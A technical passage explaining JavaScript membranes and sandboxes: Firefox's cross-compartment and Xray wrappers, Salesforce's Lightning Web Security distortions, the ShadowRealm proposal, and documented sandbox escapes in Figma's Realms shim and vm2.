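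Firefox needs a membrane because its user interface uses JavaScript, as web pages do, and often has to handle objects from the page the user is visiting. Firefox's developers call the interface code chrome code, a term unrelated to Google's browser. According to Mozilla's *Script Security*, this code runs with system privileges, so an attacker who compromises it can take over the user's computer.

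### Where the boundary lies

A compartment is a set of objects that can refer to each other directly. Code in one compartment refers to an object in another through a cross-compartment wrapper, which is a proxy for the real object. Mozilla has moved the boundaries between compartments twice since 2011.

Firefox 4 had one compartment per origin (the combination of protocol, host and port), as Gal describes in *Compartments*. In 2012, Mozilla switched to one compartment per global object, the object that holds a page's global variables. Every window, frame and sandbox has its own global object, so a page and a frame from the same origin then had to reach each other through wrappers, although these wrappers did not restrict access.

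These wrappers slowed programs down without protecting anyone. De Mooij (2018), in *Same-compartment realms*, explained that a compartment had come to represent both a security membrane and a global object with its associated data, which the language standard calls a realm. Mozilla separated the two in Firefox 62 and assigned the wrappers to the compartment, according to its *Split JS::Compartment from JS::Realm*. In Firefox 67 and 68, Mozilla let realms of the same origin in one group of tabs share a compartment, so their objects can refer to each other directly. Compartments belong to zones, which are the units of garbage collection. *Script Security* still describes the 2012 arrangement.

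### How Firefox chooses a wrapper

Firefox represents the privileges of running code as a principal, of which there are four kinds:

- The system principal belongs to the browser's own code and passes every security check.
- A content principal stands for the origin of a web page.
- An expanded principal is a list of origins. Mozilla created it for code such as extension scripts, which need access to particular sites but not to the whole browser.
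- A null principal has almost no privileges. Firefox gives one to sandboxed frames.

One principal subsumes another if it allows everything the other allows. The system principal subsumes all the others. An expanded principal subsumes each origin on its list, but no origin subsumes it, even if the list has only one entry. This gives an extension script access to the page it works on without giving the page access to the script.

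Two comparisons determine the wrapper:

| Receiver subsumes owner | Owner subsumes receiver | Wrapper | What the receiver can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | transparent | everything |
| yes | no | Xray | the native version of the object |
| no | yes | opaque | nothing |
| no | no | cross-origin | a few properties of window and location objects |

Firefox makes the comparison when it creates the wrapper. The wrapper does not need to check the caller after that, because the result normally stays the same for as long as both compartments exist.

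Window and location objects are an exception. Web pages can change how browsers compare their origins by setting `document.domain`, so two pages that start with the same origin can end up with different ones. To avoid replacing wrappers when this happens, a Mozilla developer proposed using the cross-origin wrapper for these objects between any two web pages, even pages of the same origin. According to a comment in a March 2026 copy of the source code, this wrapper leaves all security decisions to its target, which is itself a proxy. The check for these objects therefore happens at each use.

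Sandboxes are another exception, at least in older versions of Firefox. Privileged code can create a sandbox to run a script in, and a setting that was on by default gave the script Xray wrappers even for objects of its own origin.

### One access in each direction

Suppose browser code has a reference, `win`, to a page's window and calls `win.confirm`, which shows the user a question with OK and Cancel buttons.

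1. Firefox looks for an existing wrapper for the window in the browser code's compartment. If there is none, it compares the principals. The system principal subsumes the page's principal but not the reverse, so it creates an Xray wrapper.
2. The browser code reads `confirm` through the wrapper and gets the browser's native method, even if the page has replaced it.
3. The browser code calls the method and the user clicks a button. The answer is a boolean, which is data, so it comes back unwrapped.

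Firefox's C++ code for calls that exchange objects closely resembles Miller's `wrap`. In a September 2025 copy, the code enters the target's realm, wraps `this` and every argument for the target's compartment, makes the call, and wraps the result for the caller. A comment in the code refers to "the other side of the membrane".

Writing the wrappers in C++ also avoids the error that JavaScript proxies cause when a program calls its own copy of a `Map` method on a wrapped map. Firefox's wrappers have a hook for such calls that runs the built-in method in the map's compartment, with the real map as `this`.

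If browser code passes one of its own objects, `settings`, to a function in the page, the page gets an opaque wrapper because its principal does not subsume the system principal. The page can store the reference or pass it on, but it cannot read the object's properties or call its methods. To let the page use the object, the browser's developers have to share it explicitly. `cloneInto` copies an object into the page's compartment, and `exportFunction` makes a function available there. The browser cannot take back a cloned object by cutting a wrapper, because the page has its own copy.

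Firefox also had an older wrapper for this direction, the Chrome object wrapper, which could expose parts of a privileged object to a page. Extra layers of wrapping could defeat a check it relied on. The wrapper always allowed access to properties of standard prototypes, such as the methods that all arrays share, on the assumption that another part of Firefox had already replaced the privileged prototype with the page's own. But Mozilla found that this code removed only one layer of wrapping when it tested for a standard prototype. If there was a second wrapper underneath, the code did not recognise the prototype and did not replace it, while the Chrome object wrapper still gave the page access to its properties. The proposed fix was to remove every layer before testing.

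### Xray vision

Most of the policies discussed so far protect an object from the code that borrows it. Xray vision protects the borrower. Privileged code is allowed to do anything with a page's objects, but the page's author may have altered them to mislead it. Mozilla's *Xray Vision* illustrates this with `confirm`:

```js
// in the page
window.confirm = function () { return true; };

// in browser code
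win.confirm("Share your location?");                   // asks the user
win.wrappedJSObject.confirm("Share your location?");   // returns true
```

The second call in the browser code bypasses Xray vision, so the page's function returns the answer that should come from the user. That function runs with the page's privileges, so the page has not taken over the browser. But the browser code acts on the false answer with its own privileges, which makes it a confused deputy.

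Kerschbaumer, Ritter and Braun give a subtler example in *Hardening Firefox against Injection Attacks*. A privileged function takes a page element, reads its `ownerDocument` property, and returns the HTML of that document. The attacking page redefines `ownerDocument` to point to a frame from another website, so the function returns HTML that the page could not read itself. The example is simplified, since the same-origin policy should already stop the page from getting a reference to the other site's document, but the method would work with any object the attacker can reach or create. With Xray vision, the privileged function gets the element's real document.

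Xray vision can ignore the changes a page makes to its objects because elements, windows and other parts of the page exist in two forms. Firefox keeps the authoritative version in C++ and reflects it into JavaScript for scripts to use. The page's changes affect only the JavaScript reflection. The Xray reads the C++ version directly, so it does not have to detect or undo those changes, and it does not show properties that the page has added.

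Built-in JavaScript objects such as `Date` did not have Xrays until versions 31 and 32 of Gecko, Firefox's browser engine. For a long time this mattered little, because a page normally stores such an object as a property of its window, where the Xray already hides it. But pages can also send browser code an event whose `detail` property holds any value. Kerschbaumer and his co-authors describe this as a new attack vector that Mozilla had to close. Most built-in objects also keep their contents in C++, so the existing Xray method worked for them.

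Ordinary objects and arrays have no C++ version to fall back on, so Mozilla had to invent rules for them. The aim was to let browser code treat an untrusted object as a simple table of values:

```js
// in the page
const order = {
    item: "lamp",
    address: { street: "Main Street" },
    get price() { return 0; },
    total() { return 5; },
    constructor: "fake"
};

// in browser code, through an Xray
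order.item;             // "lamp"
order.address.street;   // "Main Street"
order.price;            // undefined
order.total();          // TypeError
order.constructor;      // the standard constructor
```

The Xray hides `price` and `total` because using either would run the page's code in the middle of a privileged operation. A getter could change the object while the browser's C++ code was reading it, which could corrupt memory. The Xray also hides the fake `constructor`, because browser code may rely on the standard properties that every object inherits. If Firefox has no Xray for a kind of object, it gives the browser code an opaque wrapper instead.

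Van Cutsem's warning against membranes that replace values only partly applies here. The page and the browser code get different versions of `confirm`, but the browser code is supposed to get the native one, which does not need to match the page's.

Sometimes browser code needs the page's version, for example to use a function that the page has defined. It can then waive the Xray through `wrappedJSObject`, as in the second call above, or with `Components.utils.waiveXrays`. Waivers are transitive, so everything reached through a waived window is also waived, and reading any property of a waived object may run the page's code. `unwaiveXrays` restores the protection. Browser code can therefore hold two references to one window that behave differently, which is an exception to Firefox's rule of one wrapper per object.

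Chrome handles the same problem differently, using Isolated Worlds to separate an extension's JavaScript objects from those of a page, although both can use the same document. Kerschbaumer and colleagues note that the extension cannot see properties the page has added, as in Firefox, but it can see a change to a built-in property such as an element's ID. They also cite a case in which code in one world gained access to objects in another.

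### Cutting wrappers to free memory

Wrappers keep their targets in memory, and in a browser one target can keep many other objects in memory too. Every page element refers to its document, even after a script has removed the element from the page. The document refers to its window, and everything else on the page can be reached from the window. A reference to one object can therefore keep an entire page in memory, often many megabytes, according to The Architecture of Open Source Applications, a collection of accounts by software developers.

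Firefox add-ons ran with full privileges at the time, and many kept references to objects from pages the user had closed. Mozilla's engineers called the leftover memory a zombie compartment. Mozilla's *Firefox 15 plugs the add-on leaks* (2012) attributes at least 90% of the add-on leaks Mozilla had seen to this mistake. The four most popular add-ons in Mozilla's catalogue had all leaked. Mozilla published advice, helped authors with repairs and downgraded leaky add-ons in its catalogue, but reports kept coming. Its list eventually had over 100 confirmed cases, and most authors never fixed their add-ons.

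Kyle Huey, a Mozilla engineer, proposed that Firefox should cut the references itself. Mozilla's *Remove support for Chrome -> Content leaks*, the bug report for his change, describes what happens when a page closes:

1. Firefox goes through the table of wrappers in each privileged compartment and finds those whose targets belong to the closing page.
2. It removes each of these wrappers from the table and clears the wrapper's reference to its target.
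3. It replaces the wrapper's handler with one that throws an error on every access.

The add-on still has its variable, but it now refers to what Firefox calls a dead object, so the garbage collector can free the page. Unlike closing Miller's gate, this frees memory, but Firefox has to visit every wrapper. It can find them because the membrane already keeps a table of wrappers to preserve object identity.

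Without a shared switch, a wrapper created after the existing wrappers are cut would work normally, so the current code can also mark a realm as closed. Firefox then does not create new wrappers for that realm's objects. Mozilla's developers use this stricter method for sandboxes and add-on windows.

Firefox cuts the wrapper for the window itself only when the tab closes. When a user follows a link, the old page goes away but the tab stays open, and browser code still needs its reference to the tab's window.

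Huey's change applies only to wrappers that privileged code holds. Cutting wrappers between websites would break sites, because web standards require that code holding a page element can still use its document and window. A Mozilla developer acknowledged in the bug report that the change technically violates this rule for add-ons too, and said the team had accepted this to stop the leaks.

In the same report, an add-on author complained that his code now failed. It had removed an element from a page and later tried to check whether the element still had a parent, which threw an error because the page had closed. The developers preferred this early error to a subtle one. If a dead element had appeared to have no parent, the add-on might have tried to insert it into another page, which would have failed anyway.

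The errors could also cause new leaks. A developer of Mozilla's add-on toolkit reported in a separate bug that the errors kept interrupting cleanup code. He told Mozilla's other engineers that "instead of fixing a leak it create some". The cleanup had run too late, after the page's objects were already dead. Code that uses revocable references therefore needs to release its resources even when some of those references no longer work.

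Mozilla's measurements suggest that the change was worth this trouble. Mozilla (2012) tested eight add-ons known to leak. All eight left zombie compartments before the change, and none did afterwards. The change caused a new leak in add-ons built with older versions of the toolkit, but Huey soon found a simple fix.

In another test, the browser opened 150 popular websites in separate tabs with a leaky version of McAfee SiteAdvisor installed. After it closed them, Firefox 14 used 4.8 times as much memory as Firefox 15. This difference is close to a best case because that version of SiteAdvisor leaked memory on every page. The two browser versions may also have differed in other ways.

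Data from people using test versions of Firefox on Windows is more representative. It counted ghost windows, which usually indicate a leaked page. The average fell from between three and four to less than one. The worst 5% of measurements typically had at least 15 or 20 ghost windows before the change and at least two afterwards. Some ghost windows are false alarms, so the true number of leaks was probably lower.

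After the release, Mozilla reported that a few add-ons still leaked and a few others had stopped working properly. About a year later, it described zombie compartments from add-ons as "more or less impossible".

The later decision to let realms share a compartment made access between them faster but revocation less precise. Objects in realms that share a compartment refer to each other directly, so there is no wrapper to cut. Mozilla's developers ran into this problem when they considered putting the browser's own sandboxes into a single compartment. They could still cut the wrappers that led to a sandbox from other compartments, but code in the shared compartment could keep using the sandbox's objects.

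### After the browser split into processes

Before Firefox 48, released in August 2016, the desktop browser ran its user interface and every web page in one operating-system process. Mozilla then moved the user interface to a separate, privileged process. Wrappers work only within one process, so user-interface code can no longer use a page's objects through them and has to exchange messages with code in the page's process instead.

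Wrappers still matter inside each page's process, because some privileged code runs there, as do the extension scripts that modify the page. In February 2020, Firefox had only eight processes for ordinary web pages, so unrelated websites often shared one. Mozilla has since put different sites in separate processes on the desktop. Wrappers are therefore needed less between websites, and are now probably used mainly to separate pages from privileged code and extensions.

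Process separation also limits the damage if the wrappers fail. An attacker who takes control of a page's process through a bug in the browser's C++ code can ignore the wrappers inside that process, but still has to exploit the privileged process to reach the user's files. *Mohabi*, by Sharma, Balaji and colleagues, describes a research version of Firefox that runs the JavaScript engine in its own sandbox to keep bugs in the engine from affecting the rest of the browser.

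Mozilla's published security record is more about attacks on privileged code than wrapper failures. Kerschbaumer and colleagues list five vulnerabilities from 2017 to 2019 that let web content run with system privileges. When they grouped the injection attacks in Mozilla's bug tracker, the three main causes were HTML built from strings, the `eval` function, which runs a string as code, and web addresses that contain JavaScript. In each case, the attacker only needs to get a string into privileged code. A string is data, so a membrane lets it through unchanged, and if privileged code then runs the string, the attacker's code has the browser's privileges.

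Mozilla therefore had to change the privileged code itself. Its engineers rewrote 54 uses of `eval`, restricted what the browser's internal pages could load, and blocked new uses of `eval` in privileged code, with a few exceptions. The work took about 4,000 hours over 18 months. Kerschbaumer and colleagues do not count the vulnerabilities caused by faulty wrappers, so their record is not enough to compare the two kinds of failure.

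## Distortions in Salesforce's Lightning Web Security, and ShadowRealm

Mozilla could write its membrane in C++ because it controls the browser. Salesforce, which sells business software that runs in web pages, has to build one in ordinary JavaScript and fit several boundaries into a single page. A Salesforce page can contain components from Salesforce, from the customer's own developers and from companies that sell add-ons. By default, they all share one global object and one set of built-in objects. Salesforce's *Understand How LWS Architecture Affects Component Performance* shows how one component can break the others, perhaps by accident:

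```js
Object.prototype.toString = function () { return ""; };
```

After this line runs, a test such as `myObj.toString() === "expected"` can fail in any other vendor's code. Components could also read and overwrite each other's cookies. Salesforce therefore requires each vendor to use its own namespace and puts the boundaries between namespaces.

### From Lightning Locker to Lightning Web Security

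Salesforce's earlier system, Lightning Locker, replaced sensitive objects with secure versions. A component that used `window` got a `SecureWindow`, and the document and its elements had similar wrappers. According to Salesforce's *Secure Wrappers*, in the older of Salesforce's two component frameworks these wrappers enforced an allowlist of properties for each type of element. Reading any other property across a namespace boundary returned `undefined`. Locker's proxies also slowed components down. According to the trade site Salesforce Ben, they could pile up in layers when a component passed certain types of data to its children.

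Lightning Web Security (LWS) gives each namespace its own realm, with its own built-in objects, so the line above changes `toString` only for the namespace that ran it. *How Lightning Web Security Compares to Lightning Locker* explains that components can also import components from other namespaces and use `window` and `document` without needing a secure version of either. Salesforce still uses Locker for customers who switch LWS off.

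### How near-membrane connects a sandbox to the page

A component has to display something on the page, so a realm on its own would be useless to it. Salesforce connects the realm to the page with near-membrane, an open-source library. npm's *@locker/distortion* describes the package of rules that Salesforce publishes as "Lightning Web Security near-membrane distortions". near-membrane's README, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *JavaScript Near Membrane Library*, calls the page the blue realm and the sandbox the red realm. The page is the inside of this membrane, since its objects are the ones that need protection.

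To get a new realm, the library creates an iframe, a page embedded in the main page, and then removes it from the document. Leaving it attached would be unsafe because its code could reach the main page's window through `window.top`, which no program can delete. In the detached iframe, JavaScript's own features still work, but the browser's functions throw errors. The library then makes global names such as `document` refer to proxies for the page's objects.

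Suppose a component in the sandbox runs this code:

```js
const link = document.createElement("a");
link.addEventListener("click", onClick);
```

1. `document` is a proxy for the page's document. Reading `createElement` from it fetches the page's function. If the function has no distortion, the component gets a proxy for it.
2. The component calls that proxy. The string `"a"` is a primitive value, so it crosses unchanged. The membrane unwraps `this`, so the function runs on the real document.
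3. The function returns a new element, and the component gets a proxy for it.
4. `onClick` belongs to the sandbox, so the membrane makes a proxy for it on the page's side, and the browser stores that proxy as the listener. When the user clicks, the browser calls it, and the membrane wraps the event for the component.

The membrane reuses its proxy for `onClick`, so a later `removeEventListener` call works.

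The library sets up the sandbox's proxies lazily, when a program first uses them. A browser provides a vast number of objects and functions, and most programs use few of them, so this makes new sandboxes quick to create. The library does not set up proxies on the page's side lazily.

With several sandboxes, all communication between namespaces goes through the page, so each namespace needs only one membrane. If an object from namespace `other` reaches namespace `c`, the page holds a proxy for the object, and `c` holds a proxy for the page's proxy. The library always reuses the page's proxy, so the object never has more than two layers of proxies, however often it goes back and forth.

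Unlike in Miller's membrane, when a component changes a property of a proxy, the change is visible only in the component's own namespace, and the real object stays the same. These changes are similar to the private changes in DecentJS, except that they are never merged back.

### Two distortions

A distortion is a replacement for a particular page function. The sandbox gets a proxy for the replacement, never for the original. The mechanism is essentially a table lookup, and a simplified version for `document.cookie` shows how it works. In JavaScript, that property has two functions, one that runs when a program reads it and one that runs when a program assigns to it.

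```js
const prefix = "LSKey-c$";
const { get: getCookie, set: setCookie } =
    Object.getOwnPropertyDescriptor(Document.prototype, "cookie");

const distortions = new Map();

distortions.set(getCookie, function () {
    return getCookie.call(this).split("; ")
        .filter(c => c.startsWith(prefix))
        .map(c => c.slice(prefix.length))
        .join("; ");
});
distortions.set(setCookie, function (text) {
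    setCookie.call(this, prefix + text);
});

function distort(original) {
    return distortions.has(original) ? distortions.get(original) : original;
}
```

When a component in namespace `c` sets the cookie `foo=1`, the browser stores it as `LSKey-c$foo=1`. When the component reads its cookies, it sees `foo=1` but no cookies from the platform or other namespaces. Salesforce's *How Lightning Web Security Works* gives this prefix but warns developers not to rely on it, because Salesforce may change it without notice.

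The other example concerns HTML. Assigning a string to an element's `innerHTML` property replaces the element's contents with whatever HTML the string contains. All components share the page's `<html>`, `<head>` and `<body>` elements, so LWS removes dangerous HTML when a component writes to one of these. It leaves the component's own elements alone:

```js
const { set: setInnerHTML } =
    Object.getOwnPropertyDescriptor(Element.prototype, "innerHTML");

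distortions.set(setInnerHTML, function (html) {
    setInnerHTML.call(this, isShared(this) ? sanitize(html) : html);
});
```

LWS treats other functions according to how a component could use them to get out of the sandbox:

| Function | What happens under LWS |
|---|---|
| `localStorage` | a component sees only the entries of its own namespace |
| `eval` | the code runs, but inside the sandbox |
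| `document.write` | throws an error, because it can insert scripts that run in the page's own realm |
| `Worker` | throws an error, because a worker runs a script outside the sandbox |
| `fetch` | works normally, except for addresses that contain `/aura` or `/webruntime`, which the platform uses internally |

The lookup uses the identity of the original function, so it works however a component reaches that function. However, another iframe from the same site has its own copy of every built-in function, and the table would not contain those copies. The README gives this as one reason the library does not let sandboxed code use other realms.

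The table also has no entry for functions that Salesforce has not considered. LWS leaves these functions unchanged, according to Salesforce's *Look Up Distortion Details in Lightning Web Security Distortion Viewer*. A new browser function that turns strings into running code would therefore get past LWS until Salesforce added a distortion for it. Salesforce has already had to block two fairly recent additions of this kind, `setHTMLUnsafe` and `parseHTMLUnsafe`. Locker's allowlists for elements instead hid whatever Salesforce had not approved, but LWS's approach lets most existing libraries run without changes.

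### Integrity without security or revocation

Near-membrane's README says the library preserves the integrity of the page by limiting the side effects of sandboxed code. It lists security as a non-goal, saying that the library "does not provide security guarantees" and that programmers have to implement them "on top of the distortion mechanism".

With an empty distortion table, a component could not change the page's `Object.prototype`, but it could read every cookie that scripts can read and send them to its author with `fetch`. Although it would hold only proxies, it would have almost the same authority as the page. Protection against a malicious vendor therefore depends on the distortions, and Salesforce has to get each one right.

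The README does not describe a way to revoke a sandbox's access either. A program can't revoke it by removing the iframe, because the library has already removed the iframe and the code inside keeps running by design. A switch inside a distortion would be a caretaker for only one function, and the component would keep its access to the undistorted functions and the elements it had already obtained. Full revocation would need a switch in the library's own traps.

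Salesforce probably has little need for revocation. Its components belong to the page as long as the page is open, and closing or reloading the page ends every sandbox. Letting a customer disable an add-on while the page stays open would require revocation.

### What it costs, and what fails silently

Salesforce says, without giving timings, that the slowdown from a few thousand proxies is negligible but becomes observable in the tens of thousands. In its example, a component creates a `Set` from its own array. `Set` belongs to the page, so the page has to read the array through the membrane. The slowdown is slight for 1,000 entries and very noticeable for 100,000. At the 0.34 microseconds per read that Van Cutsem and Miller measured in 2010, 100,000 reads would take 34 milliseconds, or about two frames of animation. Engines are faster now, but a membrane does more work per read.

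The same problem affects data that a component loads through Salesforce's platform, because the page owns the resulting array. In another of Salesforce's examples, a loop runs `data[i] += data[i] + 1` for each element, which is two reads and one write through the proxy. The advice is to copy the data into the sandbox first:

```js
const copy = JSON.parse(JSON.stringify(data));
```

Copying may read every element through the membrane, but it does so only once, and the component can then use the copy without going through proxies. Salesforce also suggests processing large data sets on the server and using plain objects instead of `Set` and `Map`. LWS can slow down pages with very many elements too, because each operation on a page element crosses the boundary.

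Wrong results are harder to notice than slow ones. In June 2026, Salesforce warned developers in a blog post by Tim Dionne, one of its engineers, about components that return wrong data in production without an error. Three of his cases come from the membrane or its distortions:

- A component looks up a `localStorage` entry that another namespace wrote. It gets `null`, as if the entry didn't exist.
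- A component receives an object from another namespace and changes it. The component that sent the object keeps seeing the old value.
- A component sends an object to another namespace, and LWS fails to unwrap the proxy. The receiver gets `null` or an incorrect value.

Dionne recommends copying an object before changing it and sending changes back in an event. When data has to cross between namespaces, he suggests converting it to a JSON string, which crosses without a proxy. Browser extensions that listen for a component's events have a similar problem, since they receive `null` in place of a proxied object.

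These failures support Van Cutsem's warning about membranes that replace values. The cookie distortion causes no trouble as long as a namespace uses only its own cookies, because no other code needs to use the same names for them. Changing a shared object does cause trouble, because both components are written as if they see the same object. If the membrane threw an error on the write, as a Racket chaperone does, the developer would see the mistake immediately. Salesforce presumably accepted silent failures because many existing libraries modify objects they receive, and an error would stop them.

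### ShadowRealm's callable boundary

Salesforce is also trying to get realm creation built into JavaScript. ShadowRealm, a proposal to TC39, would let a program create a realm directly, without a detached iframe. A program could delete every property of the new realm's global object, unlike `window.top` in an iframe. The realm would run code synchronously, so a sandboxed component could ask for an element's size and get an immediate answer.

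The boundary is stricter than near-membrane's. Only primitive values and functions can cross it:

```js
const realm = new ShadowRealm();
const save = realm.evaluate("(x) => { globalThis.saved = x; }");

save(42);                // works
save(() => 7);           // works, and the realm gets a wrapped function
save({ price: 42 });     // TypeError
```

TC39's *ShadowRealm API* (2025) defines the steps of such a call. The engine passes primitive arguments on, puts a new wrapper around each function, and throws an error for any other object. It then calls the original function and applies the same rules to the result. If the function throws, the caller gets a new `TypeError` instead of the thrown value. This procedure is very close to Miller's `wrap`, except that `wrap` also wraps ordinary objects, which ShadowRealm rejects.

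An earlier version let objects cross. According to philomates (2021), in *Hanging in the Shadow Realm with JavaScriptCore*, who implemented the proposal for Safari's engine, closer investigation showed that passing objects made it fairly easy to leak the outer realm's global object to the code inside. If the sandbox receives any ordinary object from the page, one line can be enough:

```js
const pageGlobal = settings.constructor.constructor("return globalThis")();
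```

`settings.constructor` is the page's `Object`, and its constructor is the page's `Function`, which compiles a string into a function that runs in the page's realm. ShadowRealm's wrapped functions don't have this weakness because each one inherits from the `Function.prototype` of the realm that receives it. Near-membrane's proxies can also prevent the leak, but only if the library handles every route correctly, whereas the engine enforces ShadowRealm's separation even if the programmer makes a mistake.

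TC39's members also considered copying objects across the boundary. *Realms Integrity w/ a shared DOM*, a discussion document from that period, reports that copying seemed fast enough but caused problems for existing membranes. A program that asks for the same object twice gets two copies that aren't equal, and neither copy shows later changes to the original. The document suggests that the browser could track which copy belongs to which object, which is part of what a membrane already does.

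### A membrane made of functions

The engine keeps no map from functions to their wrappers, so if the realm has a function `f`, `realm.evaluate("f") === realm.evaluate("f")` is false, and a function that goes out and comes back has two wrappers around it. ShadowRealm therefore has the identity problems that near-membrane solves, and it also can't pass objects across the boundary. Writing for Salesforce as one of the proposal's sponsors, Balter (2022) says in *Introducing ShadowRealm* that ShadowRealm needs a framework on top and isn't designed for direct use.

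Such a framework can represent an object by a token and a few functions. Symbols, JavaScript's unique values, are suitable tokens because they count as primitives and nobody can forge them. The following sketch handles property reads:

```js
// in the page
function read(token, name, gotData, gotRef) {
    const value = objectFor.get(token)[name];
    if (isData(value)) gotData(value);
    else gotRef(tokenFor(value));
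}

// in the ShadowRealm
function proxyFor(token) {
    if (!proxies.has(token)) {
        proxies.set(token, new Proxy({}, {
            get(shadow, name) {
                let result;
                read(token, name,
                     v => { result = v; },
                     t => { result = proxyFor(t); });
                return result;
            }
            // ... and the other traps
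        }));
    }
    return proxies.get(token);
}
```

When sandboxed code reads `folder2.index`, the trap calls the page's `read` with the folder's token and two callbacks. The index is an object, so `read` looks up its token and passes it to `gotRef`, and the sandbox turns the token into a proxy. `tokenFor` always returns the same token for the same object, so the sandbox gets the same proxy each time. `objectFor` and `proxies` can be weak maps because JavaScript now accepts symbols as weak-map keys.

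This design also makes revocation easy. The sandbox can reach the page's objects only through `read` and a few similar functions for the other traps, so a switch in those functions cuts off the whole realm. The functions the page holds from the sandbox need the same switch.

This design is slower, because a single property read now involves a call across the boundary, two new wrapped functions and a call back. Philomates had based the first version of the wrapped functions on the engine's code for `bind`, which its compilers did not optimize well. Apple's engineers suggested writing the wrappers in JavaScript so that the engine's existing optimizations could apply to them.

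### Where the proposal stands

SpiderMonkey's *TC39 meeting, May 25-26 2021* (2021) reports that TC39 declined to advance ShadowRealm that May because of concerns about its ergonomics for some uses. The proposal moved to stage 3 in July, after the committee had split off the disputed feature, direct access to objects in another realm, into a proposal called getOriginals, according to SpiderMonkey's *TC39 meeting, July 13-16 2021* (2021).

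Browser developers then found that integrating ShadowRealm with browsers was harder than implementing the JavaScript part. A new realm needs some of the functions that browsers add to JavaScript, such as those for handling web addresses, but not those that depend on a page. In *ShadowRealm*, a set of slides from Mozilla, Minor reports that Firefox had an implementation of the JavaScript part in August 2022, switched off by default. Work on the rest had stalled because there weren't enough tests and because Firefox's code assumes that every global object belongs to a document or a worker. Minor described the proposal as "not implementable" until someone reviewed which browser functions it would include and wrote enough tests for them. The options he offered were to drop the browser integration, return the proposal to stage 2 or withdraw it.

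According to the list of presentations in Patiño and Paradis's *ShadowRealm*, the proposal moved back to stage 2 in September 2023, and a new request for stage 3 followed in December 2024. The February 2025 draft is at stage 2.7, meaning TC39 has approved the design in principle and is waiting for tests. In a June 2026 copy of TC39's list of proposals, ShadowRealm was still below stage 3, and its latest meeting notes were from February 2025.

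Deciding which browser functions to include in ShadowRealm has been difficult. The sponsors proposed a criterion they called confidentiality, but the reviewers of the HTML standard found the term confusing, according to Chimento's *ShadowRealm FYI Update* (2024).

Browser makers have not shown much enthusiasm either. Ms2ger (2024) asked in *Enable ShadowRealm* for WebKit to switch the feature on. A WebKit developer replied that they were "really conservative about enabling this" after earlier turmoil and wanted to know what other browsers would do. In Chromium's *Intent to Prototype* (2024), Chrome's developers announced an experimental version but recorded no signal of support from Firefox or Safari. They also warned that ShadowRealm is "not a sufficient security boundary for many threat models", because the code inside shares a process and memory with the page. They recommend it for running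 trusted code, whereas Salesforce's distortions have to stop malicious vendors. Firefox's task for the remaining browser integration, mgaudet's *Web Platform Integration for ShadowRealms*, was still open in August 2026.

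## Paths around the wrapper, and how Hardened JavaScript closes them

A membrane controls only the references that pass through it. It can guarantee that no bare reference gets across only if the two sides share no place where one can leave a reference for the other. In ordinary JavaScript, they usually share several such places.

Suppose the real folder and Bob run in the same web page, with Alice's membrane between them. They still share the page's built-in objects, including `Array.prototype`, from which every array inherits methods such as `push`. Any code in the page can add a property to `Array.prototype`.

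```js
// in the folder's code, on the inside
Array.prototype.mailbox = folder;

// in Bob's code, on the outside
const found = [].mailbox;
found.open("notes.txt");   // works, even after Alice closes the gate
```

Bob's empty array has no property called `mailbox`, so the engine looks on the array's prototype and finds the real folder. This lookup doesn't go through a wrapper, so no trap runs. Alice can't fix this by wrapping `Array.prototype`, because the engine attaches it to every array Bob writes as `[]` without passing it through the membrane.

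In this example the folder cooperates, but Bob could also act alone by replacing `push` with his own function. The next time the folder's code pushed a file onto a private list, the engine would call Bob's function with the real file as its argument. Programmers call this tampering prototype poisoning. Van Cutsem's *Designing “least-authority” JavaScript apps* shows a rogue module using it to make a shared log silently stop recording messages.

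Global variables are another shared place, and give Bob powers that nobody lent him. In Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, any module can import the file system. Van Cutsem's rogue module uses it to read a file of credentials. A membrane around the log wouldn't prevent this, since the module doesn't need the log.

Other references get out because the engine, or the sandbox's own code, creates an object and hands it over without involving the membrane:

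- **Errors.** If a program runs out of stack space, the engine throws an error object that no line of the program created. It belongs to the realm of whichever function was running at the time, which may be on the other side.
- **Promises.** A promise stands for a result that will arrive later. JavaScript's `async` functions always return the engine's own kind of promise, even if the sandbox has replaced `Promise` with a safer version.
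- **Callbacks.** If inside code calls a method on an object that Bob supplied, Bob receives every function it passes as an argument.

### Separate built-ins, and Figma's plugins

Giving each side its own realm, as Salesforce does, removes the shared prototypes. But Bob can then reach the host's powers through the constructors of any unwrapped object from the outer realm, and a single unwrapped error can be enough for a complete escape. ShadowRealm avoids this leak by rejecting objects.

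Figma, which makes a design tool that runs in the browser, ran into this shortly after it launched third-party plugins in 2019. It ran them with the Realms shim, a library maintained by the company Agoric that imitated a forerunner of ShadowRealm. On September 14, a GitHub user called XmiliaH published a way out of the sandbox, and three more reports followed within about a week. Warner (2019), in *Realms-shim Security Updates*, describes the four bugs:

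- An error at the wrong moment left an internal switch in its unsafe position, which gave sandboxed code the real `eval`.
- When the shim rejected suspicious code, it threw an error object from the outer realm, and the sandboxed code could catch it.
- One of JavaScript's reflection functions gave access to a function object from the outer realm.
- Sandboxed code could change how arrays list their items. Its own code then ran in the middle of the function that the shim used to stop errors from leaking.

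Figma stopped approving new plugins on the day of the first report, and later blocked updates to existing ones. It applied Agoric's patches, but also spent nine days moving to a different sandbox, which it shipped on September 25. The new sandbox ran plugins in QuickJS, a separate JavaScript engine written in C and compiled to WebAssembly, a binary format that browsers can run. Figma's *An update on plugin security* (2019) reports that an audit of the published plugins found no sign that any had exploited the bugs.

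Figma traced this class of bug to the shim treating outside objects as inside objects, or the reverse, which was possible because one engine ran both. QuickJS represents objects so differently from the browser's engine that neither could treat the other's objects as its own. With QuickJS, some plugins ran more slowly, and plugin authors lost the shim's main convenience, the ability to debug their code in the browser's ordinary debugger.

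### vm2

The Node.js library vm2 is closer to a full membrane than the Realms shim was. It runs untrusted code with a separate set of built-ins and connects the two sides through proxies. According to cmdresearch's *JS Sandbox Fundamentals*, vm2 uses a weak map to give each object a single proxy and gives that proxy the matching built-in prototype on the receiving side, so that `instanceof` works in both realms.

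Researchers have broken vm2 many times. In July 2023 its maintainer, Patrik Simek, ended the project, writing that it faced an escape "so complicated that fixing it seems impossible". He revived it in late 2025, and in January 2026 another critical flaw appeared. The Hacker News' *Critical vm2 Node.js Flaw Allows Sandbox Escape and Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) explains that vm2 sanitized the callbacks that sandboxed code attached to the sandbox's own promises, but did not properly sanitize those attached to the engine's promises, which `async` functions returned.

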